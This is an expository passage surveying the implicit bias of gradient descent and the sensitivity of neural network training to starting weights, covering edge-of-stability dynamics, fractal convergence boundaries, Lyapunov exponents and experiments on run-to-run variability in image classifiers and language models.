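When the initial weights are large, they barely change during training, and the result is the smallest-norm fit (0.4, 0.2), matching the kernel prediction. If the initial weights are small, u₁ grows exponentially, twice as fast as u₂, so the first feature accounts for nearly all of the fit before the second has much effect. The result approaches (0.5, 0), which uses only the first feature. These models are called diagonal linear networks, and Town and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Woodworth and others that such networks tend toward sparse fits like this one.

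### Small starts in ReLU networks

The known rules are less complete for ReLU networks. Boursier and colleagues proved one for networks with one hidden layer and orthogonal inputs. As the scale of the random starting weights tends to zero, gradient flow ends at an exact fit with the smallest possible sum of squared weights.

For example, if there are 100 orthogonal inputs of length 1, all with label 1, fitting each input with its own neuron requires a sum of squared weights of at least 200. A single neuron whose input weights point along the sum of the inputs can fit them all with a total of only 20. In the proof, the neurons first turn towards a few shared directions while their weights are still tiny. One group then grows until it fits either the positive or the negative labels, and another group fits the rest.

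The theorem assumes that at least one neuron with a positive output weight starts out active on every positively labelled example, and that there is a matching neuron for the negative labels. With 25 positive and 25 negative examples, a random neuron has about one chance in 67 million of meeting the first condition. Town and colleagues report a 2025 result that networks with fewer than about 2ⁿ neurons, where n is the number of examples, usually fail to reach the smallest-norm fit. They proved that a width growing like log n is enough to come within a constant factor of the smallest norm.

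That is a weaker selection rule, because many different functions can have a norm within a constant factor of the smallest. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) finds another difference from linear regression, which does not select among the training examples. For ReLU models with one or two neurons and sufficiently high-dimensional inputs, the selected fit depends on a subset of the training examples, and the data determine which examples belong to it.

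### Selection by an explicit penalty

Weight decay changes the loss, so it can select the same solution whatever the initial weights. In Model A, under gradient flow, it shrinks w₂ in proportion to e^(−λt), so w₂ reaches zero only in the limit of long training. If λ = 0.001 and w₂ starts at 0.3, it is still about 0.27 at time 100, long after w₁ has settled. If training stops then, the prediction still depends mainly on the initial weights, even though the penalised loss has a unique minimiser.

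Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci (2020), in *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, give an example in which the penalised loss has one minimiser, instead of the two in Model B. A single ReLU neuron returns α·max(u, 0) on its training input, and the penalised loss is (1 − α·max(u, 0))² + ½(u² + α²). The only minimiser is u = α = 1/√2, where the output is ½. For wide enough networks with one hidden layer, Wang and colleagues derive all the minimisers from the solutions of a convex problem. Those solutions form a convex set, so the convex problem has either exactly one solution or a continuous range of them.

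Both cases occur when a ReLU network with one hidden layer, one input and one output fits a set of points. Suppose the penalty applies to the neurons' input and output weights but not to their biases, and the network also has an unpenalised linear term. A neuron with input weight a and output weight c bends the graph at one point, changing the slope by |ac|. Its penalty ½(a² + c²) is at least |ac|, with equality when |a| = |c|. The least-penalty fit therefore minimises the total change of slope. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines always achieves this minimum, but other functions may achieve it too.

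The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) have more than one least-penalty fit. Joining them with straight lines gives slopes of 0, 1 and 2, so the slope changes by 2 in total. The function 2max(x − 1.5, 0) also passes through all four points and has the same total change in slope, but bends only once. At x = 1.5, the joined lines give 0.5 and this function gives 0, and every value in between belongs to some least-penalty fit. If the last point is (3, 1) instead, the slopes are 0, 1 and 0, and the joined lines are the only least-penalty fit.

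In *Sparsest Piecewise-Linear Regression of One-Dimensional Data*, Debarre, Denoyelle and colleagues (2020) proved that, in general, the least-penalty function is unique exactly when the data do not bend the same way at any two neighbouring interior points. They describe non-uniqueness as much more common.

*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) describes the whole set of solutions for these networks and shows that they can differ only by a limited amount. Suppose the labels come from a function whose slope never exceeds L, and the inputs are m evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. Every least-penalty fit is within 2L/m of the true function throughout the interval, so with 100 points and L = 1, no two such fits differ by more than 0.04. Hanin did not study whether gradient descent with a vanishing penalty reaches one of these fits.

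Penalising the biases as well restores uniqueness. Boursier and Flammarion (2023) showed in *Penalising the biases in norm regularisation enforces sparsity* that the penalty for a bend at position x is then √(1 + x²) times its change of slope. For the first set of four points, the penalty is √2 + √5 ≈ 3.65 for the joined lines and 2√3.25 ≈ 3.61 for the single bend. The single bend is now the only least-penalty fit.

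The strength of this preference depends on where the inputs lie. Adding 100 to all four inputs leaves the single bend preferred, but reduces its advantage from about 0.04 to about 0.0000002. The penalised problem still has a unique solution, but a very small disturbance could make a training run end elsewhere. Boursier and Flammarion argue that penalising biases is nevertheless more realistic for studying implicit bias, because gradient methods update biases and other weights in the same way.

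### Selection by volume

Another proposal is that the architecture mainly determines which solution training picks. On this view, the probability that training finds a function is roughly proportional to the probability that randomly drawn weights produce it. This holds exactly for linear regression with independent standard normal starting weights. Training from random weights gives the same distribution as drawing random weights on the condition that they fit the data, because in both cases the data fix one part of the weights and the rest keeps its normal distribution.

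Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested the claim for larger networks in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). In one experiment, they trained a two-hidden-layer network a million times on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, using stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the small-batch form of gradient descent. They recorded how each trained network labelled 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways. They used a Gaussian process, which is exact only at infinite width, to estimate what random weights would do.

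The same few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for a given labelling typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for the random weights. Mingard and colleagues concluded that SGD is not the main source of the network's bias, although settings such as the batch size have smaller effects.

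The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ suggests. Errors on different images were nearly independent, and some images had much higher error rates than others. Two accurate methods that tend to misclassify the same few images will concentrate on the same labellings. In the same experiment, the neural tangent kernel was an imperfect guide to SGD's outcomes. Its average error was similar, at 1.69 per cent, but the labellings it produced covered only about 66 per cent of those outcomes by probability.

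A more direct test is to draw random weights until some fit the data. Chiang and colleagues reported in 2022 that this method, called Guess and Check, had similar test accuracy to SGD. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this match to a poor choice of starting weights. They trained 2,000 small image classifiers on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the earlier starting weights, the average test accuracy was 83.6 per cent for SGD and 82.8 per cent for random fitting networks. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3 per cent and the random networks did not improve. The earlier weights were so large that once the network had classified all 16 images correctly, the loss and its gradient were tiny and training almost stopped, with some images still close to the boundary between the classes.

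*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answer can depend on the network's width and depth. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from a few linear measurements by writing it as a product of weight matrices. As the width grows, random weights that fit the measurements become no better than chance at predicting the remaining ones, because the entries of the product become independent and the measured part carries no information about the rest. As the depth grows, the product approaches a rank-one matrix, and random fitting weights eventually recover a rank-one target. The depth result requires a network without activation functions and a rescaling of the weights. For two-layer networks without activation functions, an earlier theorem guarantees that gradient descent from small initial weights recovers the matrix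 at any width.

The amount of data also matters. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studies networks whose weights can only be 1 or −1, which makes it feasible to estimate how many weight settings reach each test accuracy. For the paper's basic network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images with the average accuracy after gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing images.

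| Training images | MNIST, random | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally shrinks as the data grow. They suggest this reconciles the results of Peleg and Hein, who used at most 32 examples, with work by Yang and colleagues (2026), who used more data and found that typical fitting networks often do as well as trained ones. The gap in percentage points does shrink, but the ratio of the error rates does not always. With 30 MNIST images, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as trained ones, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

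Even similar accuracy wouldn't prove that training selects solutions by volume. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled by volume with networks trained by AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent, on modular arithmetic. Both kinds had learned the task, but after they memorised some additional noisy examples, the sampled networks kept about 95 per cent accuracy on the task and the trained ones about 75 per cent. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) also points out that adding data changes which minima take up a large share of weight space. Volume seems to explain part of the selection, but it doesn't accurately predict which function a run will return.

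### What a selection rule leaves open

A selection rule can give a unique outcome that still depends on the initial weights, as w₂ does in Model A. Weight decay removes this dependence if training lasts long enough, but a slight change in the labels can still make the best fit jump.

Training may also pick a solution the designer doesn't want. Boursier and colleagues note that how well small-norm functions predict new data depends heavily on the true function. Suppose a model is trained on (2, 1) with label 1, and its designer wants it to return the second feature. The right answer on (0, 1) is then 1. Ordinary gradient descent from zero gives 0.2, and the four-weight model with α = 0.01 gives 0.007. The model with rescaled units gives 0.96, but only because the change of units happened to favour the second feature. All three results are unique and repeatable. Adding the training example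 (0, 1) with label 1 would leave w₁ = 0, w₂ = 1 as the only exact fit, and all three procedures would then return the second feature.

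## Why a small change in the starting weights can grow

In Model A, two runs that start close together stay close together. With other losses, a tiny difference in the starting weights can grow many millions of times larger. Neighbouring paths can move apart because of the shape of the loss, or because the step is too long for the loss's curvature.

### A bound on the growth

The curvature of a loss in some direction is its second derivative in that direction. Suppose the curvature is at least −K throughout a convex region that contains two gradient-flow paths, θ and φ, and let d be the distance between them. Then

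d/dt(½d²) = −(∇L(θ) − ∇L(φ))·(θ − φ) ≤ Kd²,

which gives d(t) ≤ d(0)·e^(Kt). The lecture notes *{ Euclidean, Metric, and Wasserstein } Gradient Flows* (2016) derive this bound. A convex loss has K = 0, so its paths never move apart.

The bound guarantees continuity at every finite time, but it can be very weak. With K = 0.1 and t = 200, the factor e^(Kt) is about 485 million, so an initial gap of 10^(−10) could grow to about 0.05.

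Actual growth is often much slower, because K measures the worst curvature in the region. For a class of networks without activation functions, *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proves a bound on the negative curvature near a gradient-flow path, and this bound shrinks as the path approaches a good fit. Similar exponential bounds apply to the distance between gradient descent and gradient flow. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe these exponential bounds as far too pessimistic in practice.

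### Basins and their boundaries

Even if the weights at every finite time depend continuously on the starting weights, their limit may not. For example, if a model with one weight w returns w²x₁ + wx₂ and is trained only on the input (1, 0) with label 1, the loss is ½(w² − 1)² and gradient flow is dw/dt = 2w(1 − w²). The weight converges to 1 if it starts at 10^(−6) and to −1 if it starts at −10^(−6). Both limits fit the training example exactly, but on the input (0, 1) the first model returns 1 and the second returns −1.

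Near zero, w grows like e^(2t), so these runs take until about time 7 to get most of the way to their end points. Starting a million times closer to zero delays them by only about another 7 units of time. Starts can be chosen close enough to keep the gap small up to any fixed time, but no choice keeps it small for all times. The continuity theorem of Petit and colleagues for very wide networks also covers only fixed time intervals.

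The set of starting weights that lead to a given end point is its basin of attraction. Here the basins are the positive and the negative numbers, and zero is the boundary. A starting weight drawn from the standard normal distribution has about an 8 in 10 million chance of falling within 10^(−6) of zero. A change of that size therefore almost never affects which end point a run reaches, although the two predictions are still equally likely under the random draw.

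Two runs in the same basin can also move far apart before converging to the same weight. If the weights start at 10^(−6) and 2 × 10^(−6), the gap between them grows about 260,000-fold, to 0.26, and then shrinks to zero as both approach 1. A gap that grows during training therefore does not prove that the trained models differ.

### What finite steps add

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies a small gap between two sets of weights, in a direction of curvature h, by about 1 − ηh. The gap grows if h is negative, as it does under gradient flow. It also grows if h exceeds 2/η, because the step overshoots zero by more than the original gap. *Train faster, generalize better* (2015) gives general bounds on this growth. If the gradients at any two points differ by at most β times the distance between them, one step stretches a gap by a factor of at most 1 + ηβ. If the loss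 is also convex and η is at most 2/β, the step doesn't stretch the gap at all.

Overshooting can create basin boundaries that gradient flow does not have. With step size 0.4, the one-weight model follows the rule

w(next) = w(1.8 − 0.8w²).

Under gradient flow, every positive starting weight leads to 1. Under this rule, a start of 1.499 also leads to 1, but a start of 1.501 jumps just below zero and leads to −1. The outcome switches again at about 1.812 and 1.862, and then infinitely often as the start approaches √3.5 ≈ 1.871, beyond which the run diverges. The step size is small enough for both end points to be stable, since the curvature there is 4, which is below the limit of 2/η = 5.

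### The edge of stability

On a quadratic loss, a curvature above 2/η makes gradient descent diverge. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks by full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step, and tracked the sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction. The sharpness usually rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it. The loss went up and down from step to step but, unlike in the quadratic case, fell over longer periods. They called this regime the edge of stability.

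Smaller steps can keep the sharpness below the threshold, but they slow training. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained an image classifier with steps small enough to approximate gradient flow, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Staying below the threshold throughout would have required a step size under 0.0009. They found training with such small steps unreasonably slow for standard networks on the CIFAR-10 images. Sharpness rose less in wider networks and on easier tasks.

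The oscillation lowers the sharpness, which keeps training from diverging. Suppose the weights swing a distance x to either side of a centre along the sharpest direction. Expanding the gradient around the centre gives a term ½x²∇S, where S is the sharpness. This term has the same sign on both sides, so it doesn't cancel, and each step also moves the weights toward lower sharpness. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the oscillation shrinks, the sharpness rises again and the cycle repeats.

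Cohen, Damian and colleagues describe the exact path in this regime as highly sensitive to the starting point, and as often chaotic when several directions oscillate at once. They therefore modelled its average over the oscillations, which they call the central flow. With one oscillating direction and time counted in steps, it is

dθ/dt = −η(∇L(θ) + ½σ²∇S(θ)).

The variance σ² of the oscillation has the one value that keeps the sharpness at 2/η. In experiments on six small architectures, including a transformer, this flow generally stayed close to full-batch gradient descent in weight space and gave similar predictions, while gradient flow took a different path.

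The approximation was less accurate at larger step sizes, with ReLU instead of a smooth activation function, and after large spikes in the oscillation. Cohen, Damian and colleagues did not know whether a better flow could handle large steps or whether the real path is too chaotic for any flow to follow. Where the approximation works, two runs with quite different oscillations can presumably have nearly the same average path. But averaging doesn't remove basin boundaries, so in the one-weight example, starting weights just above and just below zero still lead to opposite predictions.

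Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the central flow by an informal argument. In *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, Berthier (2026) obtained it as a limit for losses of the form g + εh, where g forms a steep-sided valley and εh slopes gently along it. When ε is small, the weights oscillate from one step to the next, the cycles in sharpness take about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley takes about 1/ε steps. The central flow describes only the drift. Berthier calls these results conjectures with strong supporting evidence, and notes artificial examples in which the prediction fails.

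Other models keep the cycles in sharpness. *Edge Flow* (2026) uses a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, which reproduces the overshoot when the sharpness first reaches 2/η. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) shows that the central flow is the average of a more detailed model over these cycles, and extends both models to momentum methods such as Adam.

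### Step sizes close to the limit

Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*, studied still larger steps, up to the largest that allow convergence. Their simplest loss is ½(uv − y)², which is Model B's when y = 1. For almost every start (u, v), gradient descent converges to a minimiser if the step size is below

η* = min{1/|y|, 8/(s + √(s² − 16y(uv − y)))}, where s = u² + v²,

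and fails to reach any minimiser if the step size is above η*. For the start (3, 1) with y = 1, s is 10 and η* is 8/(10 + √68), or about 0.44. The largest curvature at this start is about 11.4, so a quadratic approximation would wrongly predict divergence for any step size above 0.18.

Gradient descent can converge at such step sizes without following gradient flow. From (3, 1), gradient flow ends near (2.85, 0.35), but gradient descent with step size 0.4 ends near (0.58, 1.72). Liang and Montúfar prove that when u and v are single numbers, the only continuous functions of the weights that stay constant under gradient descent are those that are constant everywhere. Gradient descent therefore has no exact replacement for the conservation law used to locate Model B's end points.

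For a fixed step size with η|y| below 1, the starts that converge fill a bounded region with a smooth boundary, apart from exceptional sets of zero volume. On the boundary, their formulas reduce to a simple rule for the scaled error e = η(uv − y), which lies between −2 and 2:

e(next) = e³ − 3e.

If e = 2 cos α, the next value is 2 cos 3α, so each step triples the angle. A difference of 10^(−6) between two starting angles grows to more than 1 radian after 13 steps. Runs that start close to the boundary follow this motion for a while before they converge or diverge.

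As a result, starts that are arbitrarily close together can have very different outcomes. Liang and Montúfar prove that, for any norm from the smallest possible upwards, every neighbourhood of a boundary point contains starts that reach a minimiser with that norm. Other starts in the neighbourhood reach minimisers where u² and v² differ by more than any chosen amount, and others reach the saddle at (0, 0), where the gradient is zero but the loss is not at its minimum.

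A random start almost never reaches the saddle or a minimiser with a squared norm above 2/η, because such starts have zero volume. Much of the sensitivity remains even when these starts are excluded. If the start is drawn from a tiny neighbourhood of a boundary point, training still has a positive probability of ending in any given range of squared norms between 2|y| and 2/η. With y = 1 and step size η = 0.4, the squared norm can therefore end anywhere between 2 and 5.

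Liang and Montúfar also measure the complexity of the motion by its topological entropy, the exponential rate at which the number of distinguishable paths grows with their length. They prove that the entropy is at least log 3, so the number of distinguishable N-step paths grows at least roughly as fast as 3^N.

The trained function is much less sensitive to the starting weights than the trained weights are. As in Model B, all the minimisers define the same function, so only starts from which training diverges or reaches the saddle give a different one. The one-weight model shows that basin boundaries can also separate different predictions, but the theorem on ½(uv − y)² does not establish this for networks in general.

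The boundary's location also limits what can be concluded about ordinary training. With y = 1 and step size 0.01, every boundary point is about 20 units from the origin, so a start near (1, 1) is far from the boundary. Reducing the step size moves the boundary further away but does not remove it.

### Fractal boundaries

Weight decay makes the outcome of this problem harder to predict, although it leaves Model B with only two minimisers, which define the same function. Liang and Montúfar prove that, for penalties within a certain range, gradient descent converges to either the nearer or the farther minimiser, and that for some starting weights on the boundary, an arbitrarily small change can change which one it reaches.

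The boundary between convergence and divergence also becomes self-similar. Once the problem's symmetries are removed, it consists of three smaller, distorted copies of itself. Liang and Montúfar estimated its box-counting dimension, a measure of how fast finer detail appears, at 1.249 in one example, compared with 1 for a smooth curve. By a general scaling rule for such boundaries, specifying the starting weights 1,000 times more precisely would reduce wrong predictions of convergence by a factor of only about 180, instead of about 1,000 for a smooth boundary.

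When the steps are small enough, training again converges to the nearest minimiser. For the start (3, 1) with y = 1 and λ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees convergence for step sizes below about 0.43, and convergence to the nearest minimiser for those below about 0.21. Both guarantees hold for almost every start.

The theorems extend to matrix factorisation if the starting columns meet certain orthogonality conditions, as those of scaled identity matrices do. For general starting weights and for products of three matrices, Liang and Montúfar found similar patterns in experiments but have no proof. They trace the effect to folding, in which the update maps several separate regions of weight space onto the same region. They show that updates fold weight space in a related way for networks with polynomial activation functions, but they do not show that this always causes chaos.

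They also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on 50 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. In one test, they kept the starting weights fixed and varied the step size η. At moderate step sizes, the final sharpness closely followed 2/η. At larger step sizes, it jumped irregularly from one step size to the next and took almost every value below 2/η.

In another test, they trained a smaller network with weight decay and a fixed step size of 0.05, from 90,000 starts on a grid in a two-dimensional slice of weight space. On this grid, the starts that reached a low loss, those that stalled at a higher loss and those that diverged formed intricate, fractal-looking patterns. Similar patterns appeared without weight decay. The starting weights had norms between about 36 and 48, whereas a common random initialisation for ReLU networks would give this network a norm of about 10. The patterns are therefore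 weak evidence of how training behaves from ordinary starts.

The set of step sizes that allow training can also have a fractal boundary. Liang and Montúfar cite 2024 experiments by Sohl-Dickstein that found such a boundary.

### Lyapunov exponents

A Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which a very small gap grows. If d(t) is the gap after t steps, the largest exponent is generally the limit of

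(1/t)·log(d(t)/d(0))

as the starting gap shrinks to zero and then t goes to infinity. A positive value means that small gaps keep growing exponentially. For the rule e(next) = e³ − 3e, the exponent is log 3, or about 1.10, for almost every starting value. Training runs are finite, so experiments estimate a finite-time version instead.

Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2025), in *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks*, measured the effect of a small change in the starting weights on a network with one hidden layer of 64 tanh neurons. They trained the network on 60,000 MNIST digits by full-batch gradient descent, from 50 random starts. For each start, they made several copies of the network, changed every weight in each copy by a random amount of at most 10^(−8), and tracked the average distance between the copies and the original.

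At step size 10, the distance grew exponentially for about 30 steps and then levelled off. The mean exponent was about 0.68, so the distance nearly doubled at each step during this growth. Exponents were not positive at small step sizes but became positive between step sizes 1 and 10. The network reached 90 per cent test accuracy fastest at a step size of about 7.5, where nearly every start had a positive exponent, so training can succeed even when small distances grow quickly. Other activation functions, deeper networks and a convolutional network gave qualitatively similar results.

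In a follow-up, *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026) summarised the weights at each step by a single number and recovered the exponent from that summary. They used the same network and data, so this supports the method but does not independently replicate the result.

### Which claims of chaos have a proof

A finite-time exponent can be positive without chaos. In the one-weight example under gradient flow, the gap between runs started at 10^(−6) and 2 × 10^(−6) grows with an exponent of about 2 over the first few units of time. Yet both runs end at the same point, and gradient flow with a single weight can't be chaotic. If a run converges to an isolated, stable minimiser, small gaps eventually shrink, so any exponential growth is temporary.

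Definitions of chaos also differ. Robert Devaney's widely used definition requires sensitivity to the starting point, a dense set of repeating paths, and mixing between all parts of the space. Liang and Montúfar show that gradient descent on the convergence boundary follows a one-dimensional rule that meets this definition. They also show that gradient descent on the whole space does not meet it when u and v are vectors with at least two components.

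| Claim | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent follows a chaotic rule on the convergence boundary | Proof | The loss ½(uv − y)² with η\|y\| below 1 |
| Weight decay makes the boundary self-similar | Proof, with a numerical estimate of its dimension | The same loss with a penalty in a certain range |
| Matrix factorisation is chaotic in the same way | Proof for orthogonal starts, experiments for others | Step sizes near the limit |
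| Small gaps grow exponentially in trained networks | Measurements over about 30 steps | Small networks, full-batch training, large step sizes |
| ReLU networks have fractal basins | Patterns on a finite grid | 50 images and unusually large starting weights |
| Paths at the edge of stability are often chaotic | Observation, without a general proof | Several oscillating directions |

*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) similarly distinguishes proved, measured and conjectured links to dynamical systems theory. Farid also trained a small transformer at the edge of stability and found several curvatures 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η, although the curvature along the actual step equalled 2/η. A sharpness above 2/η therefore doesn't by itself mean that training is about to diverge.

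Outside these cases, "chaos" is usually a loose way of saying that a small change at the start can lead to a different model. This can happen without chaos, because a small change can move the starting weights across a single basin boundary. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tests directly whether small changes lead to different models by perturbing the starting weights and comparing the trained networks. Small random batches and changing step sizes alter the update rule during a run, so the theorems for a fixed step size and the full-batch exponents don't automatically apply to the training of large models.

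## Experiments on sensitivity to starting weights and randomness

Researchers can measure how strongly training amplifies small changes by training the same network many times, changing one thing between runs and comparing the results. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) did this for each source of randomness in training, varying it over 100 runs while holding the others fixed. They then varied several sources together. Their 14-layer ResNet classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 90 per cent accuracy after 500 epochs, or passes through the training data.

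### One bit in one weight

| What differed between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the data | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random crops and flips of the images | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Rounding in the graphics processor | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

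Varying all four sources together gives a standard deviation of 0.26 points. If the sources contributed separately, their variances would add up and the standard deviation would be about 0.47. The last row suggests an explanation for the difference. Summers and Dinneen changed one randomly chosen first-layer weight to the next number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. This produced nearly as much variability as redrawing every starting weight. Any source of randomness that changes the weights at all sets off the same amplification, so the size of the initial change hardly matters.

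In one pair of runs that differed by a single bit in one weight, the accuracies were 0.18 percentage points apart after one epoch and 10.42 points apart after three. By the end they were close again, at 90.0 and 90.12 per cent. The final test losses differed by about 18 million times the original change in the weight.

Such experiments can't settle continuity in Hadamard's exact sense, because a computer can represent only finitely many starting weights and can't change one by less than a single bit. They do show that the procedure problem can be extremely badly conditioned for one-bit changes.

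The effect needs at least one hidden layer. When Summers and Dinneen trained linear classifiers, one-bit changes altered no test predictions. With one fully connected hidden layer, the standard deviation of accuracy rose to 0.28 points. A one-bit change also had nearly the full effect on a larger image classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and on a small language model. On the easy MNIST digits it had about half the full effect, with networks disagreeing on 0.30 per cent of test images, compared with 0.56 per cent for the full effect.

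Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 by multiplying one random starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks classified 5.14 per cent of test images differently, compared with 5.19 per cent for networks with different seeds. The gap was wider in short runs, at 7.0 to 7.5 per cent for the altered weight and about 8.5 per cent for different seeds. The effect of a small change therefore takes time to grow, and may still depend on the size of that change if training stops early.

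### Unstable predictions and stable accuracy

Two runs can disagree on one image in ten and still have almost the same accuracy. Suppose every run classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and has an independent, even chance of being right on each of the other 1,000. The average accuracy is 95 per cent, and any two runs differ in correctness on about 500 images. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs is √(1,000 × ¼)/10,000, or about 0.16 percentage points. With a test set 100 times as large and the same mix of images, the standard deviation would fall to 0.016 points, but two runs would still differ in correctness on about 5 per cent of the images.

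Jordan argues that ordinary training behaves much like this example, so that most of the variation in test accuracy comes from the limited size of the test set. The evidence includes 60,000 runs of a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, each lasting 64 epochs. Their accuracy averaged 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.149 points. If εᵢ is the share of runs that misclassify image i, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of accuracy on n images is

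(1/n²)Σεᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points. The measured value is slightly higher, and the excess gives an estimate of how much the runs differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy is only about 0.033 points.

Another experiment split the test set into two halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Searching for a lucky seed would therefore raise the test score without producing a noticeably better model.

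Jordan connects the remaining randomness to calibration, a property that Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. For example, among images that 30 per cent of runs label as cats, about 30 per cent are cats. If the runs hardly differ in real quality, calibration implies that the variance of test accuracy on a two-class task is about e/(2n), where e is the average error rate. In the example with 1,000 uncertain images, this again gives 0.16 points. Jordan checked the formula on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it accounted for 99.6 per cent of the differences in spread between tasks.

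Calibration also implies that two runs disagree roughly as often as one run is wrong. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 results fit this closely, with 10.6 per cent disagreement and 10 per cent error. Their ImageNet results fit less closely, with about 21 per cent disagreement and 28 per cent error, so the property is only approximate.

Jordan's conclusion has limits, as estimates of the variation in real quality show.

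| Training and test data | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Estimated standard deviation of real quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 |
| BERT-Base, fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned on the same task | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a new task. Fine-tuning runs of BERT-Large, a language model that Google released in 2018, differed greatly in quality, so keeping the best of several runs can yield a better model. On CIFAR-10, doubling the step size from its best value raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but multiplied the estimated variance in real quality by five.

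The conclusion also depends on the test images resembling the training images. When Jordan tested the ImageNet classifiers on sketches of the same kinds of object, the estimated standard deviation of real quality rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points.

### Nudging one of two identical copies

*The Butterfly Effect*, by Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, tests when during training a network is most sensitive to small weight changes, not only how sensitive it is at the start. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 up to a chosen step, copied it, changed the copy's weights slightly and trained both networks to the end. Both received the same batches with the same crops and flips, and the arithmetic was deterministic. Without the weight change, both networks ended with exactly the same weights, so any final difference came from that change and the way training amplified it.

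The size of each nudge is given as a fraction of the size of the starting weights. Some nudges were in a random direction, and others followed the gradient of an extra batch, as if one network had taken an additional step. At the start of training, a nudge of 0.01 per cent along such a gradient led to a large loss barrier between the trained networks. Changing a single weight was also enough to produce a large barrier, even though the change was well below the noise from ordinary hardware.

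The network became much less sensitive to the same nudges after only 0.5 per cent of its training, or about 125 of 25,000 steps. At that point the step size was still rising gradually to its full value, a period called warm-up. After half the training, a nudge had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to cause a barrier.

Since a loss barrier can depend on the order of the neurons, Kwok and colleagues also applied the reordering algorithms from *Git Re-Basin*, but the barriers did not shrink. They infer that the networks probably compute different functions, though they can't rule out that the algorithms missed a better order.

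A comparison of the networks' internal signals, using a measure that ignores the order of neurons, supports this inference. Pairs with higher barriers had less similar signals. Averaging the two networks' outputs also improved accuracy more when their signals differed more, which would not happen if the networks always made the same predictions.

A wider network with fewer layers was the most stable of those tested, and extending the warm-up from 2 to 20 per cent of training also reduced sensitivity. Combining the two worked better than either alone but did not remove the barriers that followed a nudge at the start of training. The Adam optimiser made training less stable. The evidence on batch size and weight decay is unclear because the main text and appendix of *The Butterfly Effect* contradict each other on both.

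Image classifiers already trained on one task were generally much more stable when fine-tuned on another. After full training on CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs in 100 classes, a 50-layer ResNet showed no measurable barrier on CIFAR-10 for nudges of up to 1 per cent. The weights of the two copies still moved apart, to a final distance of about 39 after a nudge of 0.001 per cent near the start of fine-tuning and about 40 after a nudge of 1 per cent. The final weights were sensitive to the nudge even though both networks ended in the same region of low loss.

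Language models gave mixed results. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining, the initial training on general text. On two of the five tasks, the version with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. OLMo, a model with a billion weights, could also become less stable with more pretraining when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that long pretraining may fit a model too closely to its original data and leave it brittle, but they did not test this explanation.

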